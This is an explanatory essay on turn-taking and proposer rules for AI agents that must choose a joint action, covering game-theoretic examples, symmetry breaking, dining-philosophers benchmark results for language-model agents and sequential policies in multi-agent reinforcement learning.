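# Turn-taking rules for which AI agent proposes a joint action

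## What a proposer rule has to settle

A proposer rule determines which member of a group proposes a plan for the group, who answers and in what order, and what happens if the answer is no. Parliaments and committees have long had such rules. AI designers need them too, because their agents increasingly act alongside agents that other companies built. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve that meet on the same road, and coding tools in which models from different providers work on one program.

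A group of AI agents has to choose a joint action, which is a combination of one action for each agent. At the mouth of a narrow tunnel, "the left car goes and the right car waits" is one joint action, and the reverse is another. Either gets both cars through. But if the cars follow different joint actions, both go or both wait.

These agents learn their behaviour through training rather than having it programmed. An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts repeatedly, usually in simulation, and shifts towards actions that earn more numerical reward. An agent built on a language model reads a description of the situation and writes down its next action, often with no training on that task. Reinforcement-learning agents that trained together share habits that agents from another training run may not understand. Language-model agents have no such shared history, but wording can change how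 they act. When Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals in a game from "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", or translated the whole description into German, several models played differently although every payoff stayed the same.

In that game one agent, Alice, sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog, and can switch on a light for free. Bob sees only the light and guesses the animal. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong guess loses them 10. Alice can also pay 5 to remove the wall between them, which leaves the pair a safe 5. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both work perfectly if both agents use the same one. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used the light to mean cat, but GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean dog. In their written reasoning, both models defended their own reading as the natural one. Gemini did well in self-play, where an agent plays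 with a copy of itself, and badly in cross-play, where it plays with a separately developed agent. Newer models don't clearly avoid this problem. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to pay for the safe option, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

So better reasoning may not be enough for agents to coordinate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attempts to improve coordination with external structures, namely roles that define what each agent contributes and protocols that regulate when and in what form agents communicate. A proposer rule is one such structure.

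### Two agents, two plans

The same difficulty fits into a much smaller game. Two agents each choose plan A or plan B, and the payoffs (agent 1's first) are these:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Game theorists call this pattern the Battle of the Sexes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has a version with two diners who prefer different restaurants but would rather eat together than apart.

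Suppose the agents act simultaneously, so neither sees the other's current choice. If both pick their own favourite or both give way, each gets 0. They might instead randomise. There is one equilibrium in which both do so and neither can gain by changing its odds alone, and in it each agent picks its favourite with probability 3/4. (Agent 1 is then indifferent, because plan A earns it 3 with probability 1/4 and plan B earns it 1 with probability 3/4.) Their choices match in only 3/8 of encounters, and each agent averages 0.75, less than the 1 it would get by always giving way to a partner that always picks its own favourite.

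The agents do far better if they both follow a single coin that each can see. They choose plan A on heads and plan B on tails, so they never clash, and each averages a payoff of 2. Sequential action, in which each agent sees the earlier choices before making its own, also prevents clashes. If agent 1, the proposer, puts forward plan A, agent 2, the responder, accepts because it gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Agent 1 then gets 3 and agent 2 gets 1 every time, unless the rule also varies who proposes.

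### The parts of the rule

Whoever writes the rule has to settle who proposes, in what order the agents speak, who must accept, what everyone gets if nobody agrees, and whether an accepted plan binds. Bargaining theory supplies much of the vocabulary. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) describes David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model, the standard one for a committee dividing a budget. A recognition rule gives each member a probability of proposing next, called the recognition probability. A voting rule sets how many votes a proposal needs. If the proposal fails, the committee draws a proposer again, and if no proposal ever passes, every member gets zero.

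Software negotiators more often take turns. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes the two usual forms. Under alternating offers, two agents propose in turn. With three or more agents, the "stacked" version lets each agent, on its turn, accept the latest offer or make a new one, and an offer becomes an agreement only when all have accepted it. A joint action often needs every agent to go along, whereas a committee can pass a budget over a minority's objections. In the two-plan game, if one agent follows a different plan from the other, both get a payoff of zero, whatever a vote decided.

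The fallback outcome, which every agent gets if no proposal succeeds, affects the result even when a proposal does succeed. In the two-plan game it is 0 for both agents. If agent 2 could instead earn 1.5 by working alone, it would refuse plan A. If agent 1 foresees this and its own fallback is still 0, its best choice is to propose plan B and take 1. Agent 2 then gets the larger payoff, even though agent 1 still makes the proposal.

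Whether an accepted plan is binding matters little in this game, because an agent would lose by abandoning the plan alone, but it matters a good deal when one side has to deliver first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells David Hume's story of two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest and whose corn ripens at different times. The farmer with the later crop expects no help once her neighbour's corn is in, so she does not help him, and much of both crops rots.

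Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) assumes that designers will build agents that keep their public commitments, with monitoring and, if necessary, enforcement. Learned agents do not reliably fit this assumption. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's *DPBench* (2026), language-model agents sit at a table where each needs two shared forks to eat. With three rounds of discussion before each move, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. That was enough to prevent deadlock in those runs, though such agents often deadlock when they act simultaneously without talking. In *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work together, agents also shared their plans and then struggled to keep to them. The paper attributes these failures to gaps in capability, so a designer cannot rely on good incentives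 alone to make agents follow a plan.

### One reward or several interests

If all agents receive the same reward, they have no conflict of interest over who proposes. Order still affects how well the group does, for reasons of information and search. Consider a version of the two-plan game in which one plan gives both agents a reward of 3, the other gives both 1, and only agent 1 knows which is which. The better-informed agent should propose first, because each agent gets 3 if agent 1 proposes, but an average of 2 if agent 2 has to guess and agent 1 follows to avoid a clash.

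Search matters because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million. If they choose one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, the group makes ten choices, each among five options. But an early agent can choose well only if it correctly predicts what the later ones will do.

When the agents' interests differ, the order in which they propose has all these effects and also determines how the gains are divided. In the original game, the agents' total is 4 whichever plan they adopt, and the proposer gets 3. Agents, or the people who own them, therefore have a reason to compete for the right to propose, and a rule that one side finds unfair may not last if that side can leave.

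### Convention, common knowledge and equal weight

When a phone call drops, one person has to ring back while the other waits. If both ring, they find the line busy, and if both wait, the conversation is over. The philosopher David Lewis discussed this case in his 1969 book *Convention*. In the town where he grew up, the original caller rang back, which is a simple proposer rule. The rule is a convention because the opposite habit would have worked just as well, and either one succeeds only if everyone follows it.

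*Convention for One Thought* (2026) notes that Lewis's account of convention is still arguably the received view among philosophers. Lewis required people to know that some other pattern would also have worked. Tyler Burge objected that an isolated society might believe its language to be the only possible one and still speak it by convention. Burge's looser notion seems to fit trained agents better, because reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that an agent which always lets the left-hand car go first understands that another rule would have worked.

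A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. The fact becomes common knowledge when one of them says it aloud. A designer who installs the same proposer rule in every agent ensures that each has the rule, but the agents may not know that the others have it. An agent that doubts this may hesitate to propose, or propose out of turn.

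The equal-weight assumption holds that each agent should have the same chance to propose and the same say over proposals. Flatmates follow it when they draw straws to decide who suggests dinner and then give everyone one vote on the suggestion. A group can also equalize one of these without the other. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes experiments in which Guillaume Fréchette and colleagues separately varied members' votes and their chances of proposing, to find out which gives a member bargaining power.

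Designers often give agents equal weight as much for convenience as on principle. Zlotkin and Rosenschein listed symmetry among the attributes a designer might want because it simplifies the mechanism and avoids the question of which agent plays which role. In the two-plan game, though, one agent has to give way, and two agents in symmetric positions have no basis for deciding which. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute their coordination problem to the same symmetry. A lottery over who proposes solves this by assigning the agents different roles while giving them equal chances of proposing.

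### Where the question came from

In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, Boutilier (1996) asked how agents that share one utility function could settle on the same joint action. They might learn a convention, or a designer might impose one, state by state. For example, the designer can rank the agents, rank each agent's actions, and give everyone both rankings. When several joint actions are equally good, every agent keeps those in which the top-ranked agent takes its highest-ranked available action, then narrows the remainder by the second agent's ranking, and continues until one joint action is left. Each agent then carries out its own part.

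The agents send no messages, so the "proposal" exists only in their calculations. The method depends on every agent starting from the same list of best joint actions. Exact planners will have the same list, but learned agents work from estimates, and a small difference between estimates can make one agent see a tie where another sees a single best action.

When agents have different owners, no single designer can install an ordering in all of them. In *Rules of Encounter*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) treated the design of negotiation rules for computers as its own subject. They imagined designers from competing firms agreeing on a protocol before each programmed their own agent. The protocol sets which deals the agents may make and the sequence of offers and counter-offers. An agent's strategy is how it behaves within the protocol, and a learned agent gets its strategy from training.

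In one of Rosenschein and Zlotkin's examples, two postmen can exchange letters before setting out. A deal is a new division of the letters, and if they don't agree, each delivers his own sack. Under one protocol, each opens with the deal he likes best and makes concessions step by step. Rosenschein and Zlotkin did not much mind who opened, provided the protocol was symmetric and led to the deal with the largest product of the two gains. In the two-plan game that deal is the shared coin, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Agents with full information can compute this deal and go directly to it.

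This no longer holds when agents can hide information. In one case, an honest postman could expect to travel four units, while one who hid a letter travelled two. Letting the agents bargain over the odds of a lottery to decide which of them delivers everything removed the advantage of hiding a letter in that case, but it doesn't do so for every kind of task.

In *Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation*, Mohammad finds that recent work still concentrates on strategies for the alternating offers protocol and its extensions, and on mechanisms that need a trusted third party. Alternating offers does not specify which agent makes the first offer.

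### The designer's questions

A designer first has to decide whether the agents should take turns at all, since turns take time and some groups manage well without them. If the agents do take turns and share a reward, the designer next has to find the order that lets trained agents use their information best. Language-model agents need separate treatment here, because an opening message can sway the replies whatever its quality. If the agents' interests differ, the designer has to know how much the right to propose is worth and whether rotating it over repeated encounters evens out the gains. It makes sense to ask whether the agents should count equally only after these questions are settled. Any answer assumes that the agents know the rule and know that the others know it, which someone has to check. The designer also needs a procedure for when a responder refuses, a message arrives late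 or the proposer is faulty.

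## Deciding whether agents should act in turn or all at once

Taking turns lets each agent fit its action to the actions already chosen, but every agent after the first has to wait. The two-plan game is small enough that we can calculate both the gain and the delay.

### What a known order is worth

In that game, a match is worth 3 to the agent whose favourite it is and 1 to the other. If the agents act simultaneously and randomise at the equilibrium odds, each picks its favourite with probability 3/4. They then match in only 3/8 of encounters and average 0.75 each. In 9/16 of encounters both agents pick their own favourite, and in 1/16 each picks the other's.

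The agents would do better if each picked its favourite less often. If each chose by tossing a private fair coin, they would match half the time and earn an average of 1 each. But an agent whose partner tosses a coin can earn 1.5 by always picking its favourite, so self-interested agents would not keep choosing by coin toss.

When the agents know who moves first, the first mover gets 3 and the other gets 1, so if a fair coin picks the first mover, each averages 2. But acting in turn takes longer. If every decision takes one time slot, a sequence takes two, and simultaneous agents could play twice in that time. Each would average a total of 1.5 from the two plays, still less than 2. But if the same agent always goes first, the other gets only 1 per sequence and would be better off with simultaneous play.

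When n agents act in turn, they take n slots. If they act all at once, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a failure uses up only that slot, they need 1/p slots on average. If acting in turn always succeeds, it is therefore faster when p is below 1/n. In the two-plan game, p is 3/8 and 1/n is 1/2, so acting in turn is faster.

### Why identical agents collide

Many groups consist of copies of one model, which tend to make the same choice. This is useful when they need to match but a problem when they need to divide the work. In computer science, giving identical agents different roles is called symmetry breaking. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) uses a game in which two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. Copies of one deterministic policy that observe the same thing always choose the same action,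 however long they train. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that identical, anonymous processors cannot break symmetry without randomness.

Turns solve the problem only if the agents know who goes first. For agents with no names or numbers, Patil and colleagues prove that agreeing on an order is as hard as choosing different actions. A shared coin is not enough either because, as *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out, every agent sees the same random value. Agents can use the coin to pick a plan, since "heads means plan A" tells both to do the same thing, but "heads means agent 1 goes first" works only if each agent knows whether it is agent 1.

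Patil and colleagues' solution is to have each agent draw a random number and broadcast it. The numbers rank the agents after one round of messages, whatever the size of the group. Reinforcement-learning agents trained this way chose different actions every time in groups of two and three, but a policy trained with two agents failed when a third joined.

Language models can use randomness too, because a setting called temperature controls how much their answers vary. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model eight balls to collect in ten steps, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent picked it. At temperature zero the pair never finished, because both picked the most obvious ball, then changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Labelling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference. A higher temperature led them to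 pick different balls on some steps, but it worsened their results in a second task where both had to pick the same ball.

Choosing independently at random also limits how often agents can avoid picking the same target. If N agents draw from the same odds over K targets, the chance that they all choose differently is at most (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K)…(1 − (N−1)/K). For five agents and five targets, the limit is 3.8%, far below the 20% at which turns and simultaneous action take equally long. With 50 targets, the limit is 81%, and simultaneous action is the better choice. Agents reach these limits only by spreading their choices evenly, and language models bunch their choices together.

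Yuan and colleagues found that labelling agents helped once the agents had a way to connect their labels to particular work. Their prompt had each agent divide the work among the whole team and then take the part that matched its label. This succeeded 99.6% of the time across their tasks, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other's moves.

Some recent models manage without such help when they play a single copy of themselves. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that its partner was the same model, then had them play one-shot games without messages. A score of 0 meant the equilibrium payoff, and a score of 1 meant the best possible joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in three types, including the type that covers the two-plan game. Those scores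 would mean a total payoff of about 2.7 to 3 out of 4 in the two-plan game, compared with 1.5 in the mixed equilibrium.

Several smaller models did worse than the equilibrium in games where the agents had to choose different actions. Nearly all of them also did worse than the equilibrium in most team games with four to six agents and three actions each. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so those models' success in pairs may not carry over to groups. A model's success with a copy of itself also does not carry over to a separately built partner, which may follow another convention.

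### The dining philosophers

The most direct comparison of acting in turn and acting all at once is Hasan and BusiReddyGari's *DPBench*, which uses a puzzle Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. Each agent plays a philosopher, and on each move it can grab its left fork, grab its right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It sees its own state and whether the forks beside it are free. After a meal, the agent puts both forks back and is hungry again.

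The group deadlocks when every agent holds exactly one fork, because nobody can eat unless somebody gives way. The episode ends at deadlock or after 30 timesteps. Deadlock occurs only when all the agents hold their left forks or all hold their right, so agents that think alike are particularly at risk. In one run, three GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked after each decided to follow a "consistent order" and take the right fork first, which would have been safe for any one of them alone.

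The results for five agents without messages, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Agents | Episodes per condition | Deadlock, all at once | Deadlock, in turn | Meals per timestep, all at once | Meals per timestep, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.446 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34.2–74.2) | 60% (38.7–78.1) | 0.455 | 0.078 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48.1–85.5) | 25% (11.2–46.9) | 0.437 | 0.112 |
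| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) | 0.271 | 0.093 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) | 0.146 | 0.057 |
| Random play | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) | 0.303 | 0.048 |

When acting simultaneously, four of the five models deadlocked clearly more often than random play. GPT-5.2 may not have, because its confidence interval overlaps with random play's. The samples are small, so even no deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true deadlock rate of 16%.

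Acting in turn removed deadlock for three models, but Claude did no better than when agents acted all at once, and Grok still deadlocked in a quarter of episodes. The problem for both was that agents held one fork while waiting for the second. An agent can do this even when it sees what the others have taken, and if every agent does it, none can proceed. Taking turns doesn't prevent this because it only determines who moves next and doesn't make any agent release its fork.

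The benchmark's way of counting timesteps affects the comparison. When agents act in turn, each action counts as a timestep, but five simultaneous actions also count as one. In 30 timesteps, an agent therefore makes 30 decisions in simultaneous play but only six when agents take turns. GPT-5.2's deadlocks in simultaneous play came after about 12 timesteps on average, so turn-taking agents had less opportunity to get stuck, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

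The simultaneous version also has an implicit proposer rule. If two agents reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it, which settles some conflicts before they cause trouble. Without a tie-break, two agents that write to the same file might both succeed and leave it corrupted, and the deadlock figures would not include that failure.

### Ways to keep simultaneous action

Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, while keeping its actions simultaneous:

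| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Prompt to wait a turn or two at times | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.275 |
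| Fixed resource order | 20 | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.733 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 |

One round of messages barely helped Gemini. With GPT-5.2, deadlock rose from 25% to 65% when messages arrived a timestep late, and the agents did what they had announced only 29% of the time. The results for one round and three probably differ because in a single round all the agents announce their plans at once, so the plans conflict just as the actions would. In later rounds, the agents can react to what they have heard.

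Resource ordering, an old remedy from computing, has agents take shared resources in an order that ensures they can't all wait on each other in a circle. Here, even-numbered agents reached for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, so agents who follow the rule can't all end up holding the fork on the same side. The method needs no messages or turns, and it produced the most meals of the remedies for five agents, 22 in every episode. But the meals were shared unevenly, with a fairness score of 0.409, where 1 means equal shares. The method also requires a designer who can number the agents and predict which resources they will compete for.

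The improvement with ten agents is weak evidence that larger groups coordinate better. A circle of ten deadlocks only if all ten agents hold the same side, so a few agents that behave differently are enough to prevent it. In a task where any two agents can spoil the result, a larger group has more chances to fail.

### Newer models and a misleading score

A follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), tested newer models that acted in turn, in an order shuffled every round. Acting in turn was not enough to prevent deadlock. Over 30 episodes with five agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when acting in turn in the earlier test, but GPT-5.4 is not necessarily worse, because the tests differed. The new prompt asked agents to eat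 as many meals as possible, whereas the old one told them to avoid deadlock, and eating now took a turn of its own.

The follow-up also scored each episode with a single reward, which hid much of this. The reward was 1 for ending without deadlock, plus up to 0.5 for meals, minus penalties for unequal meals and idle moves. Mistral-Small 24B averaged 0.827, close to Claude's 0.866, although it deadlocked in a sixth of episodes and its agents never ate.

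With these weights, eating even lowered the average reward. Claude's meals added about 0.05, but the penalty for sharing them unequally subtracted about 0.06, and the other three commercial models also lost more than they gained. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained a Qwen3-14B model on this reward, its meals fell from 0.020 to 0.008 per agent per round, and its deadlock rate rose from 87% to 90%. This was one training run, so it doesn't establish that the reward caused the decline, but it gives designers good reason to measure finished work separately from deadlocks.

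### The price in time

When agents take turns, the delay grows in proportion to the number of agents. Grok 4.1 took an average of 9.2 seconds per decision in *DPBench*, so a round would take about 46 seconds with five agents and about 92 seconds with ten. When agents act all at once, a round takes only as long as the slowest agent's decision.

The benchmark's throughput figures reflect this, because a timestep lasts about as long as one decision in either mode. GPT-5.2 agents ate nearly four times as many meals per timestep when they acted at once, even though they deadlocked in a quarter of episodes. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of simultaneous action, because the average stops at deadlock and excludes the time a stuck group would continue to waste. Taking turns can be better when model calls are scarcer than time, since five simultaneous decisions require five calls.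 GPT-5.2 produced 0.115 meals per call in turn and 0.089 at once, while Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 0.057 in turn and 0.029 at once. Only Claude, which deadlocked just as often in turn, got fewer meals per call from taking turns.

Outside such puzzles, working in parallel can save a lot of time. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a multi-agent system that took 800 seconds with its groups working in parallel and 4,505 seconds without. They also explain why parallel work is risky for language-model agents in particular. An agent may read a file and then think for minutes while another agent changes the file, so the first agent's finished work is based on outdated information.

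*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on ten pairs of office and server-maintenance tasks, chosen because the two agents would interfere with each other. Agents working at once without coordination were about 1.5 times as fast as agents working one after the other, but they got the right result in only 13% of trials. Locks, which reserve whatever an agent is using, prevented most errors but saved almost no time. The agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial, each holding a lock on something the other needed. Letting the agents run freely and restarting one after a conflict was slower than taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that users pay for.

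Their own system fixes an order at the start but lets all agents work at once. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later agent is notified and repairs only the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as taking strict turns, but about 5% of trials went wrong because an agent misjudged a notice. An order can therefore settle whose work takes priority without making the other agents wait. The advantage over uncoordinated work would be smaller on tasks that rarely conflict.

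### Choosing between them

Simultaneous action suits agents that have separate tasks, or so many targets that they seldom pick the same one, provided the only consequence of a collision is having to try again. It also suits agents that compete for a few known resources if the designer can impose a fixed order on those resources. Based on the *DPBench* evidence, a fixed order is the first thing to try, because it was faster than both turn-taking and communication.

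Several message rounds make sense when the right division of work depends on the situation and can't be written down beforehand. Three rounds followed by an action take about four time slots, so discussion saves little time over taking turns in a group of five but a lot in a group of 20. The evidence for this is thin, coming from one older model, 20 episodes and groups of five. A single round would be quicker but is not a good substitute for several.

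Strict turns are best for small groups and for irreversible actions. Lyu and colleagues return to them for payments and outgoing emails, which an agent may send only after every earlier-ranked agent has finished. Turns also help agents from different developers, as long as something outside the agents sets the order. Turns need to be combined with a rule on holding resources. In the dining philosophers problem, for example, an agent that can't get its second fork must put down the first.

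A designer can detect a wrong choice by counting collisions, standoffs and idle agents. Frequent collisions, in which agents take the same target or overwrite each other's work, mean that agents acting at once lack a way to divide the work. The agents may notice the problem without solving it. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Qwen3 agents often recognised that the group was switching back and forth but still could not decide what to do. Standoffs, in which every agent holds something and waits, require a set order for acquiring resources or a rule that agents release what they hold, and changing the turn order won't fix them. If agents are mostly idle while the resources they need are free, the turns are too strict.

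## Ordering trained agents that share one reward

Agents can decide in turn and still act at the same moment. A controller chooses agent 1's action, then agent 2's given agent 1's, and so on through the list before all the agents move. Deciding in turn takes processing time but adds no moves to the task. When the agents share one reward, the order matters only if it leads the team to better joint actions.

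### Building a joint action one agent at a time

A joint policy gives the probability of each joint action. If o stands for what the agents observe and a₁, …, aₙ for their actions, the sequential form of the policy is

π(a₁, …, aₙ | o) = π₁(a₁ | o) × π₂(a₂ | o, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Any joint policy can be written as a product of factors, one per agent, where each factor is the probability of that agent's action given the actions already chosen. This holds whichever agent comes first. Agents that choose simultaneously can't condition on earlier actions, so they can't play "both left" half the time and "both right" the other half without also producing mismatches.

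Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) built the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) on this idea, and most later work starts from it. MAT uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and generates actions much as a language model generates words. *PMAT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that takes in all the agents' observations and relates them to one another, and a decoder that produces the actions one at a time. The decoder starts from a blank symbol to produce the first agent's action, then takes that action as input to produce the second agent's, and continues until every agent has one. The network can process all the agents in parallel during training, because the actions are already recorded, but in use it has to run once per agent.

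The justification for training agents this way is an identity called the multi-agent advantage decomposition. Let Q(o, a) be the total future reward the team can expect after joint action a, and let V(o) be what it can expect if everyone follows the current policy. The joint advantage, A = Q − V, measures how much better a is than the team's usual play. Now let Qₖ be the expected reward when the first k agents take their listed actions and the rest follow the current policy, so that Q₀ = V and Qₙ = Q. Agent k's own advantage is Aₖ = Qₖ − Qₖ₋₁, the change that its action makes once the earlier actions are settled. Then

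A(o, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(o, a₁) + A₂(o, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(o, a₁, …, aₙ).

The identity holds for every order because the intermediate terms cancel and leave Qₙ − Q₀. If each agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage, the joint action is guaranteed to be better than the team's current average, but it may still be much worse than the best joint action.

### When the order limits what the team can achieve

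With full information and perfect optimisation, the agents reach the best joint action in any order. Agent 2 works out its best reply to each of agent 1's actions, and agent 1 picks the action with the highest payoff given that reply. This gives them the largest payoff in the table, as it would if agent 2 went first.

This no longer holds when the agents see different things, as in the earlier case where only one agent knew which plan was better. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and the team earns 1 if both choose the correct side and 0 otherwise. Each side is equally likely to be correct, and only agent 1 sees which is. If agent 1 goes first, agent 2 copies it and the team always earns 1. If agent 2 goes first, it has to guess and agent 1 can't correct a wrong guess, so the team averages 0.5, the same as when both choose simultaneously.

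The better-informed agent should also go first when neither is certain. If agent 1 identifies the correct side 90% of the time and agent 2 does so 70% of the time, the team averages 0.9 with agent 1 first and 0.7 with agent 2 first, because the second agent always does best by copying the first.

However, ordering can't combine what the agents know. Suppose each agent sees only its own coin toss, and the correct side is left if the coins match and right if they differ. Whoever goes first knows nothing useful, so both orders average 0.5. To do better, the agents would have to share their observations, and then the order would no longer matter.

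MAT's encoder shares all the agents' observations, as do most of the methods that build on it. Hu and colleagues motivate their method with a football scene in which a well-placed striker should decide first, so that the teammate with the ball knows to pass. But the network that chooses the teammate's action also receives the striker's observation, so in principle it could choose the pass without waiting for the striker's decision, and any effect of the order would come through learning.

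### When the order affects what the team learns

In the climbing game, agent 1 picks a row, agent 2 picks a column, and both receive the number where they meet:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Average if agent 2 picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The best joint action is row 1 with column 1. Early in training, however, both agents choose roughly at random, so row 1 looks worst to agent 1 because of the −30, and row 3 looks best. Column 3 looks best to agent 2, because the columns average −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. An agent undervalues an action that needs a precise response because it judges the action by how it turns out alongside its partners' arbitrary choices.

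Having agent 1 go first doesn't solve this while agent 2 is still exploring. Suppose agent 2 gives the best reply to any row with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other two columns at random. Row 1 is worth 26q − 15 and row 3 is worth 5q, so row 1 is worth more only when q exceeds 5/7, about 71%. Agent 1 may stop trying row 1 long before then, leaving agent 2 little practice at replying to it. If agent 2 has already mastered its reply to row 3, it must give the best reply to row 1 about 77% of the time before agent 1 has reason to switch. Putting agent 2 first is no better, because agent 1 must then give the best reply about 78% of the time before column 1 is worth more than column 3.

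In other games the order decides the outcome. Ding, Liu and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Multi-Level Communication*, use these payoffs:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Row 2 | −6 | 8 | 0 |
| Row 3 | −6 | 0 | 8 |

Row 1 gives an average reward of 8 against random replies, and the other rows average only 0.67, so an inexperienced agent 1 picks row 1 and agent 2 soon finds the reply that gives 12. If agent 2 goes first, column 1 averages 0 and the other columns 4.67, so the pair tends to settle for a reward of 8. Over ten training runs, the pair reached the best result with agent 1 first, but easily got stuck with agent 2 first or with simultaneous choices. The lesson for a designer is to look for a leader whose part in the best plan is safe even when the others respond badly, though neither agent in the climbing game is such a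 leader.

More agents make the problem harder. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested several kinds of network on a larger climbing game, in which the agents can get the top reward only if they all choose the same action. A network covering all the joint actions could not learn their values in the time available. Another network, which broke the values into smaller parts, gave the best joint action a large negative value.

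MAT's training method can add to the problem. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and limits how far one update can change the policy. But MAT trains every agent on the joint advantage A instead of the agent's own advantage Aₖ. Suppose that, under random play, agent 1 picks row 1 and agent 2 picks column 2. Agent 1's own advantage is −2.9, but MAT trains it on −26.6, most of which is due to agent 2. Liu and Liu (2024) argue in *JointPPO* that this biases training. The effect seems closer to noise, because the joint advantage equals agent 1's own advantage when averaged over agent 2's choices, at least until PPO's limit takes effect.

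Noise early in training can still keep agents from ever learning the best joint action. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) describes a game in which two agents earn 100 if both choose B and 1 if both choose A. They lose 100 if the leader chooses B and the follower A, and earn nothing if the leader chooses A and the follower B. Against a random follower, B is worth 0 to the leader on average and A is worth 0.5, so the follower needs to be right only slightly more than half the time for B to look better. But after one early loss of 100, the leader may wrongly learn to avoid B even as the follower correctly learns not to answer B with A, and the pair may never find the 100.

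### Fixing, scoring or predicting the order

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, identifies agent ordering as a key modelling choice in methods like MAT. Trying every order is rarely practical, since ten agents can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Researchers have tested several shortcuts, mostly on battles in the video game StarCraft II, simulated football, and MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which each agent controls part of a robot's body.

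The simplest option is to rank the agents by type, using what the designer knows about the task. This is the default in Liu and Liu's JointPPO. They also tried learning the order, using a second network that takes the observations at each step and produces a graph of which agents' choices depend on which others. They then sort the graph so that each agent comes after those it depends on. This method takes a lot of computation. Both versions train the policy with PPO, but JointPPO limits the change in the probability of the whole joint action, whereas MAT limits the change in each agent's probabilities separately.

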